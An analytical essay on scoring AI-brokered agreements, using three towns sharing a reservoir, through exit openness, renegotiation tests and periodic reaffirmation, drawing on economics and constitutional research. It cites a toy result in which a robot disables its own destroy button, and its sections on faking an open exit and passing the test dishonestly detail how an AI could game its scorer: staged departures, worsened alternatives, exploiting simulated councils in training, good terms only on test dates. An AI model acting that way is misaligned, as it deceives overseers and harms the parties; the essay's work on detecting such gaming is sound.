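The experimental evidence is a single small simulation from 2025. A robot shared a grid with a simulated human who wanted to reach a particular square but was behind a locked door. The robot did not know the goal and was rewarded only for increasing the human's power, with every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the robot had no stake in keeping the door shut, unlike an AI with a success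 bonus for lasting settlements, which can gain by blocking exit or amendment.

The 2026 analysis of off-switches is closer to that case and less reassuring. In a toy model, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most assumptions, it disables the destroy button because its help adds to the human's power. It leaves the pause button working unless the human is too likely to use the buttons or would lose too much without its help. By the same reasoning, an AI that thought its water settlement was good for the towns might stop them from leaving to protect their power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and add that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate.

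They also warn that the AI's model of the world could be convenient but wrong, and they call for independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the approach fail). In the reservoir case, whoever estimates $p$ controls the score, so the estimate should not come from the AI that brokered the settlement. Such a metric may also be safer as a limit than as a goal. The 2026 paper mentions a rule that long-term human power must not fall below its starting value, but notes that this may sometimes be impossible to satisfy.

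According to a result in the same paper, a robot that maximizes human power will generally commit to its behavior in advance, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. Towns want the same assurance from each other, which is the main reason to doubt that open exits deserve a reward.

### Does an open exit weaken cooperation?

A town that expects its neighbors to leave will hesitate to pay for shared pipes. Richardson and Stähler (2018), in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, model a similar problem between two countries. The countries agree on how much weight, from 0 to 1, each will give to the other's welfare when it sets policy. Each later learns how much it has at stake, and either can quit. In an example with identical countries, a country that promised full weight quits if its stake is less than 71 percent of its partner's. The threshold falls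 to 50 percent if it promised half weight. Deeper cooperation therefore makes exit more likely, and countries that foresee this settle for less than full cooperation.

Richardson and Stähler conclude that the best agreement always keeps some chance of breaking down. Compared with the deepest agreement that carries no risk of exit, a slightly deeper one brings larger gains in nearly every case and collapses only in rare ones. They prove this for a model in which the countries can never sign away their power to quit, so the result does not show how much preventing exit would have added.

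The result also exposes a weakness in $E$. An AI that earns a point for every open year would favor an agreement too shallow for anyone to bother leaving. Three towns that promised only to exchange rainfall data, for example, could do so for fifty years with exit open throughout. The openness weight doesn't measure what the settlement achieves, so the scorer needs a separate measure of that.

Experiments suggest the option to leave can help cooperation as well as harm it. Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, had 291 people play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, both partners chose whether to make an effort or free ride, and saw only whether their joint project had succeeded. Each could expect to earn $1.47 a round if both made an effort and $1.15 if neither did. In some groups, partners could not leave. In others, either partner could end the relationship, after which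 both received a fixed amount per round. People cooperated in 48.5 percent of first rounds when they could not leave, and in 62.6 percent when they could leave and exit paid both partners equally.

The advantage faded when leaving paid well. With exit payments below a dollar, pairs were still together in 94 to 98 percent of rounds two to five. Above a dollar, this fell to 74 to 79 percent. Partners who stayed together cooperated about as often as before, but so many pairs had split that cooperation in the fifth round averaged about 37 percent, almost the same as when nobody could leave. Some of the splits were wasteful, since people began to leave for $1.05, less than they could expect to earn by staying even if both partners free rode.

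When the partner who ended the relationship got the larger share of the exit payments, most people left at the first opportunity. When the partner who was left got more, people left less often but spent more time punishing each other inside the relationship. Cooperation was highest when a neutral judge gave the larger share to whichever partner had cooperated more. An exit can therefore be open and still have terms that discourage opportunists, at least among anonymous pairs in a laboratory.

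Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, report a less encouraging result for parties who meet only once. In their simulation, players decide whether to join a commitment, then cooperate, defect or leave, and they tend to imitate more successful strategies. Free exit made players slightly more willing to commit. But when committing reduced their payoffs at all, cooperation fell close to zero, and players left more often as the payoff for leaving rose.

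Rewards could restore cooperation, depending on what players had to do to earn them. Under a strict rule, only committed players who cooperated received a reward. Under a flexible rule, any committed player who did not defect received one, and some players signed up, left at once and collected the money. Song and Han call this "opportunistic exit". The flexible rule still produced higher total welfare in some cases where leaving was valuable and the reward budget was small. A regional authority that paid towns for signing a water-sharing settlement would face the same loophole, and could close it by paying them for the water they share instead.

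The two studies probably differ because Wilson and Wu's game is repeated. A partner who free rides risks losing all the later rounds, so the threat to leave has force, whereas in a single meeting there is nothing further to lose. Towns that share a reservoir for decades look more like players in the repeated game, except when one of them must pay for something large at the start. That town may need a guarantee that the others will stay until it has recovered its money.

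### Binding that the parties accepted

The reference exit cost allows such a guarantee. Because the weight compares $c$ with $c^*$, a settlement that began with a heavy exit fee earns full credit while the fee stays at the level the towns set. The AI loses credit only for obstacles that appear later.

Parties deliberately vary how hard an agreement is to exit. Huikuri and Shim expected democracies that invest abroad to face a dilemma, because a strict clause restrains the host country but binds the democracy too. They found that these democracies sign treaties with longer commitment periods when the host is less democratic and its promises are harder to trust. They detected no such pattern among autocracies that invest abroad. If a long commitment can solve a problem of trust, its length alone does not prove coercion, and a scorer who required the same easy exit everywhere would penalize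 some agreements for a feature their members wanted.

The evidence also shows that a party can accept terms without much influence or information. Capital-exporting states had more influence over the terms, and many host governments learned what the treaties could cost only later, when investors brought claims that sometimes ran to billions of dollars. A reference cost taken from such a treaty reflects the parties' relative bargaining power when they signed it. The openness weight does not correct this weakness of $c^*$, which was noted earlier.

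Suppose the three towns agree that nobody may leave for the first five years, while they pay off the pipes. The weight is 1 throughout this lock-in, but those years provide no evidence of continued choice. The scorer could hold back the five points and award them only if all three towns are still members a year after the exit opens. The AI would then gain nothing from writing a long lock-in for towns that want to leave. But all five points would depend on one date, which would give the AI a strong incentive to influence the towns just before it. Releasing the points gradually over several open years would weaken that incentive.

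### How an agent could fake an open exit

A scorer who reads only the settlement's text is the easiest to fool. The text could let any town leave once a joint committee has certified its accounts, but the committee might never meet. Amazon's subscribers also had a formal right to cancel. An auditor can catch many such obstacles by following the exit procedure on a town's behalf, up to the last step, and recording how long it takes and who can block it. The auditor should choose the town and the date without telling the AI, which might otherwise make sure that the committee meets that week.

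Delay is harder to catch because each step can look reasonable on its own. A notice period protects the other towns, a review prevents hasty decisions, and a final accounting settles debts. Together they may keep a town paying for eight years. Measuring the total time from notice to the end of the last obligation catches this better than judging each step, provided the scorer assumes the town gives notice on the day that makes the wait longest.

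An AI could also manufacture a record of successful exits. It might invite a hamlet that uses almost no water to join in year 2, then help it leave on friendly terms in year 6. The settlement would then have one departure on record, completed on time and without penalty. The scorer should therefore give weight only to departures that left the remaining members worse off. It should also check what happened to the town that left, because a single real departure that the others punish severely may deter the other members from leaving for years, even though it counts as proof that leaving is possible.

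An AI could game amendments in a similar way. If most amendments to national constitutions are insignificant even when nobody is trying to raise a score, an AI could easily produce a steady supply of insignificant changes, such as a new reporting form one year and a corrected map the next. Expert ratings like those Tsebelis collected would help, especially if the raters don't know which changes the AI proposed. The scorer can also name in advance the clauses that matter most, here the water shares and the upkeep payments, and check whether the parties can still change them.

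An AI may also get around the weight in two other ways. It may try to have the exit rule rewritten in a way that the scorer's inputs don't capture, which is a reason to penalize changes to the rule directly. Or it may leave the exit alone and make the alternatives worse. The weight then stays at 1, because it depends on how hard it is for the town to leave, not on how good its other options are.

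## Testing whether the parties would make the agreement again

To catch an AI that worsens a town's alternatives, the scorer has to find out what the town would accept if those alternatives were intact. In the *renegotiation test*, the scorer first sets each party's outside option to $o^*$, its value without the AI's interference. The parties, or stand-ins for them, then bargain as if they had no agreement, and the scorer compares the result with the terms in force.

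An invented example with two parties shows why the first step matters. The parties divide 100 a year, with 60 going to the first and 40 to the second. Their outside options are 30 and 45, and leaving costs nothing. Apart they would get 75 in total, so the agreement creates a surplus of 25. If they bargain as equals, each should get its outside option plus half the surplus, which gives 42.5 and 57.5. The second party gets only 40 and could get 45 elsewhere, so it would rather leave.

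Now the agent cuts the second party's outside option to 20. The surplus grows to 50 and the equal split becomes 55 and 45. The current terms are 5 away from the equal split instead of 17.5, although the second party is no better off.

| What the agent has done | Outside options | Surplus | Equal split of the surplus | How 60/40 looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30 and 45 | 25 | 42.5 and 57.5 | The second party would leave |
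| Cut the second party's option | 30 and 20 | 50 | 55 and 45 | Nearly fair |
| Also raised the first party's option | 50 and 20 | 30 | 65 and 35 | Generous to the second party |

The original terms still fail the test if we allow for unequal bargaining strength. If the first party takes a share $\pi$ of the surplus, it gets $30 + 25\pi$, which is at most 55, so bargaining strength cannot explain 60. After the cut, though, it gets $30 + 50\pi$, which equals 60 when $\pi = 0.6$, so an auditor would see only a slightly stronger negotiator. The test must therefore use values for the outside options that the agent did not influence, and ideally somebody else records them before the agent starts work.

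### A weak test and a strong test

An arrangement passes the weak test if each party prefers the current terms to no deal. It passes the strong test if, in addition, there is no available change that all the parties would prefer. If two parties would get 30 and 45 without a deal, an arrangement that gives them 54 and 46 passes the weak test. But if a cheaper pump would give them 110 to divide instead of 100, both would prefer a split of 59 and 51, so the arrangement fails the strong test until they buy the pump.

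Neither test determines how the surplus should be divided. With 100 to divide, any split that gives the first party between 30 and 55 passes both. A scorer could report the distance from an equal split, but basing a reward on that distance would require deciding how much bargaining power each party should have.

Economists call an agreement *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never jointly want to replace it. They have studied the idea mainly as a problem about threats. For example, two towns that share water might each earn 3 a year if both keep to their shares and 1 if both overdraw. If only one overdraws, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. To deter cheating, the towns agree that after any violation both will overdraw forever. But once a town has cheated, both would do better to ignore it and go back to earning 3. Both can foresee this, so the threat may not deter either of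 them.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that some threats avoid this problem. The agreement could instead make the town that cheated keep to its share for a time while the other town draws freely. The injured town then earns 4 a year, so it has no reason to end the penalty early. A scorer should therefore test the penalty clauses as well as the ordinary terms, because parties who like their water shares may still have a penalty that both would abandon.

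Farrell and Maskin defined two versions of the idea. A plan is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players would never both prefer to switch to what the same plan prescribes in other circumstances. It is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if they would also never both prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof plan. The weak version is easy to satisfy. Two towns that overdraw every year whatever happens satisfy it, because their plan contains nothing better to switch to. The strong version can rule out every plan, as in one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, where two firms compete on price.

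Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the weak version in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. According to Farrell and Maskin, Bernheim and Ray then looked for sets of plans where, whenever any rival set contains a better plan, a chain of comparisons leads back to a plan in the original set that is better than a plan in the rival set. Such a set always exists.

In practice, a scorer will have trouble deciding which changes count as "available". An AI that supplies the list of possible changes can leave out the cheaper pump. If the scorer instead requires that no better agreement exist anywhere, perhaps no arrangement will pass. As a workable compromise, the scorer might let the parties and an independent engineer propose changes for a few months, and fail the arrangement only if all the parties accept the same change.

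Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions suit more than two players, because some of the players could make their own deal. With three towns, for example, two might prefer a pact that excludes the third. A town's outside option should probably include any such pact it could realistically join.

### Do agreements that people can renegotiate live longer?

National constitutions provide the largest body of evidence. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. The average lifespan was 17 years, and they estimated that only 19 percent last fifty years. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), they propose a theory of renegotiation, in which wars, coups and slower social changes upset the original bargain, and a constitution survives if the people with power gain more by changing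 it from within than by replacing it.

The 2007 version focuses on heads of government. Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. In the fifteen years before the study, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that relaxed their term limits, and their countries' constitutions remained in force.

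The theory holds that constitutions last longer if they are flexible, inclusive and specific. The evidence for flexibility looks strongest. The 2007 estimates give a constitution a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years if it is one standard deviation easier to amend than average, and a 13 percent chance if it is one standard deviation harder. On inclusion, constitutions that the public ratified, by referendum or through an elected convention, lasted longer in democracies but not in autocracies. Elkins and colleagues had expected long, detailed constitutions to fail sooner because they would be harder to adapt. Longer ones turned out to be slightly more durable, and by 2009 the theory included specificity among the features that help. The specificity prediction deserves less confidence than the other two because it was reversed after the data came in.

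The figure for flexibility also has a weakness. The 2007 study measured ease of amendment by estimating how often an otherwise average country would amend its constitution under each set of rules. Ginsburg and Melton later found that such rules had no significant effect on how often countries amend. If their later finding is right, the measure is noisy, and something else that accompanies those rules may explain part of the gap between 70 and 13 percent. The US constitution is one exception to the overall pattern, since it has lasted despite being short on all three qualities. The 2009 chapter compares it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked almost to the end of her life and lived to 122.

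If easy amendment lengthens a constitution's life, the reason may have little to do with what citizens want. The Latin American constitutions lasted because the amendments gave presidents what they wanted. The study suggests that people can reopen an agreement without shortening its life, but a long life with many amendments does not show that the parties would agree again.

### Reopening the agreement every year

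Yearly renegotiation would be far more frequent than most constitutional amendment, and people might be unable to rely on terms that are always open. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Watson, Miller and Olsen, 2020) models a relationship in which the parties may rewrite all the terms at the start of every period. A worker privately decides whether to make an effort, and a manager pays for monitoring that catches a slacking worker with probability $\mu$. Their contract sets $\mu$ for the current period and all later ones, and an outside enforcer upholds it unless both agree to a change.

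The best contract prescribes light monitoring now and the heaviest monitoring from the next period on. When the next period comes, the parties renegotiate and write the same contract again, so the heavy monitoring, which would apply only if talks failed, never happens. Prescribing it still helps because it widens the gap between the best and worst outcomes the worker can expect from later talks. The worker therefore has more to lose from a bad report, so a lower chance of being caught is enough to keep the worker honest.

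With $\beta$ as the worker's cost of effort, $\delta$ as the weight on the future and $\pi_1$ as the worker's bargaining strength, the light level is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{(1-\delta)\beta}{\pi_1\,\delta\,(1-\beta)}.$$

In the diagrams of Watson and colleagues, $\beta = 0.25$, $\delta = 0.75$ and $\pi_1 = 0.5$. Effort is worth 1 to the manager, and monitoring costs $0.75\mu$. The formula then gives $\hat\mu = 0.22$. If the parties had to keep one level of monitoring forever, they would need 0.53. Their joint gain per period is about 0.58 if they can reset the level each period and 0.35 if it is fixed. In both cases they renegotiate everything else. With a fixed level and no renegotiation, they could generally sustain effort more easily, because they could threaten punishments that they would otherwise renegotiate away.

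The model also makes favorable assumptions: there are only two parties, they can pay each other freely, their circumstances never change, and their talks always succeed. Three elected councils may do worse. But the model does show that regularly reopening an agreement need not destroy cooperation.

It also shows why ordinary renegotiation cannot serve as the test. In the model, the parties bargain from the contract they inherited, which determines what each gets if talks fail. If an AI drafted a contract with a harsh default, the towns could sign again every year because they feared that default. A renegotiation test therefore has to replace the old contract's default with $o^*$.

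### Real talks, sealed surveys and simulated parties

The most direct test is to suspend the settlement and let the towns negotiate again. They would have reason to choose carefully because their choices would have real consequences. But the authority would also have to restore any alternatives that the AI had damaged, for example by guaranteeing each town the neighboring district's original water price during the talks.

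Actually renegotiating an agreement can also do harm. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about deals made before AI transforms the economy, warns that a party that has grown stronger by the renegotiation date will demand better terms. Both sides may compete for a stronger bargaining position as the date approaches, and the original deal may break down. But the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories could not yet tell what Antarctic resources would be worth to them. Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible.

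A sealed survey is cheaper and less disruptive. An independent examiner asks each council to imagine that no settlement exists and that the district still sells water at the original price, then to state the lowest share it would accept. In the two-party case, honest answers would be 30 and 45, so a deal is possible, but the council that needs 45 would reject the 40 it gets under a 60/40 split. Neither the AI nor the other parties see the answers, which protects a council that wants out. But if the answers have no consequences, a council may give them little thought, and if a low score triggers new talks, a contented council gains by pretending that it would leave.

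People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. In that survey, 39 percent of the variation in how people departed from the average answer was noise that did not carry over from the first round to the second. An examiner should therefore ask more than once before concluding that a party has changed its mind.

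An examiner who simulates the parties with language models can set their outside options at will and repeat the talks a thousand times without alarming anyone. The results are useful only to the extent that the models reproduce the choices of particular people. Ahn and colleagues gave models descriptions of individuals and compared the predictions with those individuals' answers in four public datasets. The models predicted the average answer to each question fairly well, but after subtracting that average, their predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 percent of the differences between people. Guessing the average for everyone scored better than the model in all four datasets.

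A renegotiation test depends on those differences. If most towns would accept a share of 40 and this one would not, a stand-in that answers like the average town will wrongly accept. In the survey that was given twice, the model recovered about a tenth of the stable differences in how people answered particular questions, whereas the same people's earlier answers recovered 58 percent.

Richer descriptions helped a little, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on human answers made the predictions look more realistic but match individual people less well. In one dataset, it raised the spread of the predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific differences, against almost none on the other questions. That result is more encouraging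 for a scorer, because whether to sign a water settlement is closer to a policy question than to most survey items.

Other studies also cast doubt on how well models simulate individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that a model's low average error on personality questionnaires is not evidence that it has captured the individual. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the digital twins correctly predicted under 60 percent of people's individual choices. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites research in which simulations of people's long-term digital behavior drifted toward an "average person" with a positive slant. A stand-in with that slant would probably consent too readily.

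Language models also bargain differently from people, which can distort a renegotiation test. In the price negotiation that *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes, human pairs settled at about $230,000, the midpoint between the two sides' limits, which splits the surplus equally. Two of the language models drifted to $225,000, the least the seller could accept, whichever side they played. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that some models matched human results overall but bargained differently, while people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. According to the summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, whereas people asked for more and were refused more often. For a renegotiation test, the fact that models met fewer refusals matters more than the similarity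 in overall results.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a related problem from earlier work on supply contracts. Simulated suppliers reproduced many human patterns, but they behaved stably only when the researchers told them the minimum profit to accept. That minimum is close to an outside option, so researchers have to supply $o^*$ and can't use this kind of simulation to discover it.

The clearest warning comes from *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026). Five simulated parties bargained over a regulation for up to fifteen turns, after which an authority would decide any open issues. They reached no agreement in 314 of 315 runs. When the agents kept short notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in agreement, though some of the results were then implausibly uniform in favor of agreement. With the models' reasoning modes turned on, the talks looked livelier, but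 none of the 135 runs ended in agreement. In one scenario, agents softened their positions in 93 percent of runs and no two runs took the same path, but no run ended in agreement.

An examiner who used that simulator could therefore get almost any verdict on a settlement by deciding whether the agents keep notes. For now, simulated parties seem useful for finding terms to examine more closely and for exploring how much the outcome depends on $o^*$. The examiner should use a real survey to determine whether a particular town consents. *Personality engineering with AI agents* summarizes a way to combine the two methods, in which researchers use model predictions to make estimates from a human sample more precise without treating the predictions as interchangeable with human answers.

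### When the parties have bought insurance

Some fair agreements are bound to fail a later renegotiation test. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes, but no insurer would sell that policy after lightning has struck the house. Forethought applies the same reasoning to great powers. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the world after a rapid advance in AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, but they could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

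If each country values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to it, the even gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed $10{,}000^{0.5} = 100$ units. Both should much prefer the deal. As one side's chance $p$ of winning rises, the gamble becomes worth $10{,}000^{p}$ to it. Once $p$ passes about 0.92, this exceeds the 5,000 units it would get from an equal split, and that side would refuse the split. If the scorer tests the agreement after the race is over, the country that could have had everything is worse off with the deal and will certainly refuse.

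An AI that expected such a test would avoid brokering insurance. This would do considerable harm, because risk-sharing agreements are often the ones weaker parties need most.

The test can instead use the information the parties had when they signed. The examiner gives them, or their stand-ins, the original odds and asks whether they would accept the agreement again. The power-sharing deal passes this test, even though the country that has to share would now prefer to leave.

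This reply requires someone to reconstruct what the parties believed when they signed, perhaps years later and despite the bias of hindsight. Each party could give its estimates to the examiner at that time, but an AI that advised the parties might have shaped those estimates.

The answer can also depend on whether the examiner uses what the parties knew or what they could have known. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums. Given only the information they had then, they might well sell again. Forethought distinguishes regret about how things turned out from a mistake in the original reasoning, and suggests voiding deals that a party seriously misjudged given what was knowable at the time. That standard might protect the voucher sellers, but applying it requires deciding what an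 ordinary person could have known during hyperinflation.

The largest drawback of testing an agreement with only the information from its first day is that the result never changes. An agreement that passes will still pass fifty years later, however miserable the parties have become. The test then shows that they chose the original risk, but not that they would choose to stay now.

As a compromise, the parties could name the insured risks at signing. The three towns might agree that if drought ruins one town's own well, the others will supply it. The examiner would keep the odds of drought at their original values but update everything else, including population, the price of pipes and how well the settlement has worked. A town could then fail the test because the upkeep charges had doubled, but not because it had been lucky with the rain. The AI would have a reason to list every possible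 misfortune as an insured risk, so the parties should approve the list separately and keep it short.

### How an agent could pass the test dishonestly

An AI can still benefit from making the other parties' alternatives worse if it does so before anyone records them, or if it works through others. For example, it might advise the neighboring district to raise its prices a year before the towns start to negotiate. The examiner could compare the district's prices with those in similar towns where the AI does no business, though the comparison would be rough for a town with unusual needs.

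The AI could also learn to exploit simulated parties. If developers use a simulated council to score the AI during training, the AI gets thousands of attempts to discover what the council will accept. It may learn that the simulator approves anything that mentions fairness and a review committee, and then write settlements in that style without improving the terms. The developers should regularly compare the simulator's answers with sealed surveys of real councils and stop rewarding the AI if the two diverge. The AI should not be able to influence the simulator's prompts, memory or choice of model.

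Real people can be manipulated too. An AI helping to organize the talks could suggest that each town send its most experienced water engineer, knowing that these engineers built their careers on the settlement. The engineers might sincerely agree to the same terms again while most residents would not. Choosing some delegates by lot would make this harder, as would a separate survey of residents.

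Finally, the AI could offer good terms only when it expects a test. For example, it could waive the upkeep charge each spring before the examiner arrives and restore it in summer. Testing on unannounced dates would help, as would asking the towns about a full year's terms. But a contract with mild terms now and harsh terms later is not proof of cheating, because the best honest contract in the model by Watson and colleagues also has this form. The examiner can tell the two apart by checking whether the harsh terms ever take effect.

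## Asking the parties to reaffirm at intervals

Working out what each town would accept in fresh talks takes a lot of effort, so a scorer might prefer reaffirmation, which only requires asking the towns every few years whether they want to continue. Reaffirmation does little to help a town whose alternatives the AI has ruined, since that town would sensibly vote to stay. It is better suited to catching inattention. Towns may be free to leave, and the neighboring district's water may be cheap, but neither matters if no council has compared that option with the current arrangement in ten years.

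### Why silence is weak evidence

Payment card replacements provide an unusually clean test of how well a subscriber's silence indicates a choice to continue. When a card expires or its owner loses it, a subscription billed to it usually stops unless the subscriber enters the new card's details. In that month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it as usual. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used this change to study ten large US services, including entertainment, security and newspaper subscriptions. Using transactions from a payment card network between 2017 and 2021, they followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

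The share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by 8 percentage points a month in the two months around a card replacement, and by 2 points a month at other times. One service lost 15 points a month around a replacement and 1 point otherwise, while another lost 5 and 3. Subscribers soon used the new card about as much as the old one, and their spending on groceries and gas recovered completely, which suggests that they hadn't simply moved their subscriptions to a different card. The Danish competition authority, which Einav and colleagues cite, similarly found that subscribers whose payment fails are 70 percent more likely to cancel.

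Two models could explain the drop. Both start from $v_t$, the value of the service to a subscriber in month $t$ minus its price, which drifts over time:

$$v_t = \rho\, v_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of last month's value that carries over and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about the subscription in an ordinary month with probability $\lambda$, and cancels if $v_t$ is below zero. In a replacement month, every subscriber thinks about it. In the switching-cost model, subscribers think about the subscription every month, but changing the default takes effort worth $\kappa$. They keep the subscription in an ordinary month if $v_t > -\kappa$, and in a replacement month only if $v_t > \kappa$.

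The estimates of $\lambda$ average 0.18, at which a person who has wanted to leave for a full year has a $0.82^{12}$, or about 9 percent, chance of still paying. At the service with the least attentive subscribers, $\lambda$ is 0.045 and the chance is 58 percent. A year of silence is therefore fairly good evidence of consent at the average $\lambda$ but poor evidence at that service, and nobody could tell which case applies from a list of current subscribers.

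Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of subscriptions. Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87 percent (range 14 to 230) compared with fully attentive subscribers. In the switching-cost model, automatic renewal raised revenue by an average of 120 percent (range 17 to 259) compared with automatic cancellation. Revenue here is a discounted count of months subscribed, so inertia would inflate a plain duration score by roughly as much. At the most affected service, inattention lengthened the average subscription from 3.9 months to 14.2.

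The two models fit the data about equally well. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, but call their evidence circumstantial. The difference would matter to a scorer, because a reminder helps a council that has forgotten about the settlement but not one that dreads the paperwork. Inertia also affects some consumers more than others. Among the 1.4 percent who had used their card for a cash advance, which Einav and colleagues treat as a sign of low financial sophistication, inattention raised revenue by 227 percent. If towns are like consumers in this respect, those with a single part-time clerk will be the most likely to stay without choosing to.

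The drop at replacement can overstate how many people had wanted to leave. Someone who values a service at a dollar a month more than it costs may still not bother to enter the new card number. Others may not immediately notice that a payment has failed. About 20 percent of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months of observation, though that figure covers all accounts that left, not only those that left at a replacement. The economist Avner Strulov-Shlain, commenting on the study, also listed the effort of acting as a reason for inertia, "mostly to cancel, perhaps to renew" (Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*). The 120 percent figure has the same problem, because it compares automatic renewal with a system in which people must make an effort every month to stay, and some of them would leave just to avoid that effort.

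Other errors run in the opposite direction. Some merchants may receive the new card details automatically, in which case their subscribers never face a choice. When Einav and colleagues assumed that only half of the subscribers made an active decision at replacement, the average revenue effect in the inattention model rose from 87 to 208 percent. The simulations also hold fixed who signs up. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment with a European newspaper, which found that fewer people subscribe if the subscription renews automatically, so consumers partly foresee their own inertia.

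The share of parties that remain overstates how many want to stay if the settlement continues by default and understates it if the settlement lapses by default, so the true share lies between the two figures. Suppose that a town values the settlement at 50 and that acting takes effort worth 5. If leaving is worth 53, the town would rather go, but it stays when the settlement continues by default. If leaving is worth 47, the town would rather stay, but it drops out when the settlement lapses by default. Where an arrangement has thousands of members, as a pension scheme does, a scorer could assign the two defaults at random and report both figures. With three towns, it seems better to have no default and to send an official who stays until each council has answered.

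### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson wanted a whole legal system to lapse unless it was renewed. Writing from Paris to James Madison in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next with its debts or its laws. He calculated from French mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. This partly answers Hume's point that people, unlike silkworms, do not arrive and leave all at once. Although generations overlap, most of the people who agreed to a law will be dead by a predictable date.

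Jefferson anticipated the objection that the living can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that the power of repeal would be equivalent to an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without impediment, which is not true under any form of government. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions take over the public councils, and bribery and private interest lead members astray. A law's opponents must overcome these obstacles to repeal it, whereas if the law expires, its supporters must overcome them to renew it.

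Madison answered in February 1790 that a government that ends on a fixed date unless somebody acts might leave the country with no government for a time. A government revised so often would never gain the respect that comes with age, and the revisions would stir up factions. He also thought it fair for later generations to help repay debts that benefit them, such as those taken on to repel an invader. His most practical objection concerned property, which depends on law. As the expiry date approached, those who hoped to revive the old rules would fight those who hoped to replace them, property would lose value, and people would have less reason to work steadily.

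Madison thought the only way to avoid these consequences was the doctrine of tacit assent, under which anyone who does not openly dissent counts as accepting the established laws. He added that without it even majority rule would be hard to justify, since newcomers to a society never agreed to be outvoted.

The subscription study partly supports both men. It suggests that Madison relied too heavily on the absence of dissent, since many people who say nothing would leave if the default changed. But his worry about the interruption was sound, because some people who wanted the service lost it. His point about property applies directly to the three towns and their pipes.

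Much of the dispute is about what happens when nobody acts, and a scorer can ask the parties whether they reaffirm a settlement without making it expire. Jefferson himself later made a milder proposal, recommending in an 1816 letter that a constitution provide for its own revision every nineteen or twenty years. This gives each generation an opportunity to revise the constitution but leaves it in force if they decline.

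### How often to ask

Several American states have rules close to Jefferson's later proposal. The constitutions of 14 states require a regular popular vote on whether to call a convention to revise them, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (2026)*. Five of these states are supposed to hold the vote every 10 years, eight every 20, and Michigan every 16. Justin Long, a law professor at Wayne State University, says of Michigan's interval in WDET's *MI voters to decide if it’s time for a constitutional convention* that people need some years to find out whether the structure of their government works, and that by year 16 it is time to decide.

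A long interval can leave people without a say for years. A Michigander who turned 18 just after the vote of November 2010 was almost 34 before the question came up again. The subscription study quantifies a similar loss over much shorter intervals. One rule in its simulations ends a subscription after a set number of months unless the customer actively renews it.

| How often customers must choose | Excess revenue removed, inattention model | Excess revenue removed, switching-cost model |
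| --- | --- | --- |
| Every 3 months | 68% | 75% |
| Every 6 months | 45% | 48% |
| Every 12 months | 23% | 23% |
| Every 24 months | 8% | 8% |

Asking subscribers to choose again every two years has little effect, because by then most of those who lost interest have already paid for a long time or cancelled on their own. A water settlement need not be put to a vote every six months, however, because opinions about a reservoir presumably change more slowly than opinions about a streaming service, and a council that must reopen the matter twice a year cannot plan. The interval should depend on how quickly the parties' circumstances change and how long they need to recover their investment. If the pipes take eight years to pay for themselves, a binding vote every eight years with a non-binding survey every two would be a reasonable start.

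### Paying more for wider support

The interval can also depend on the result of the last vote. After Brexit, Northern Ireland kept many European Union rules on goods and customs under an arrangement now called the Windsor Framework. The Northern Ireland Assembly votes periodically on whether to continue the main trade provisions. If a simple majority approves them, the next vote comes four years later. If they also have cross-community support, which requires substantial backing from both unionists (who want to remain in the United Kingdom) and nationalists (who want a united Ireland), it comes eight years later. If the Assembly rejects the provisions, they end two years later.

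The Assembly held the first such vote in December 2024, and the provisions passed by 48 votes to 36. Unionist members voted against them, so the vote extended them for four years instead of eight. Members can normally petition to require cross-community support for a contested decision, but this vote was exempt. If it had needed cross-community support, 48 votes would not have been enough.

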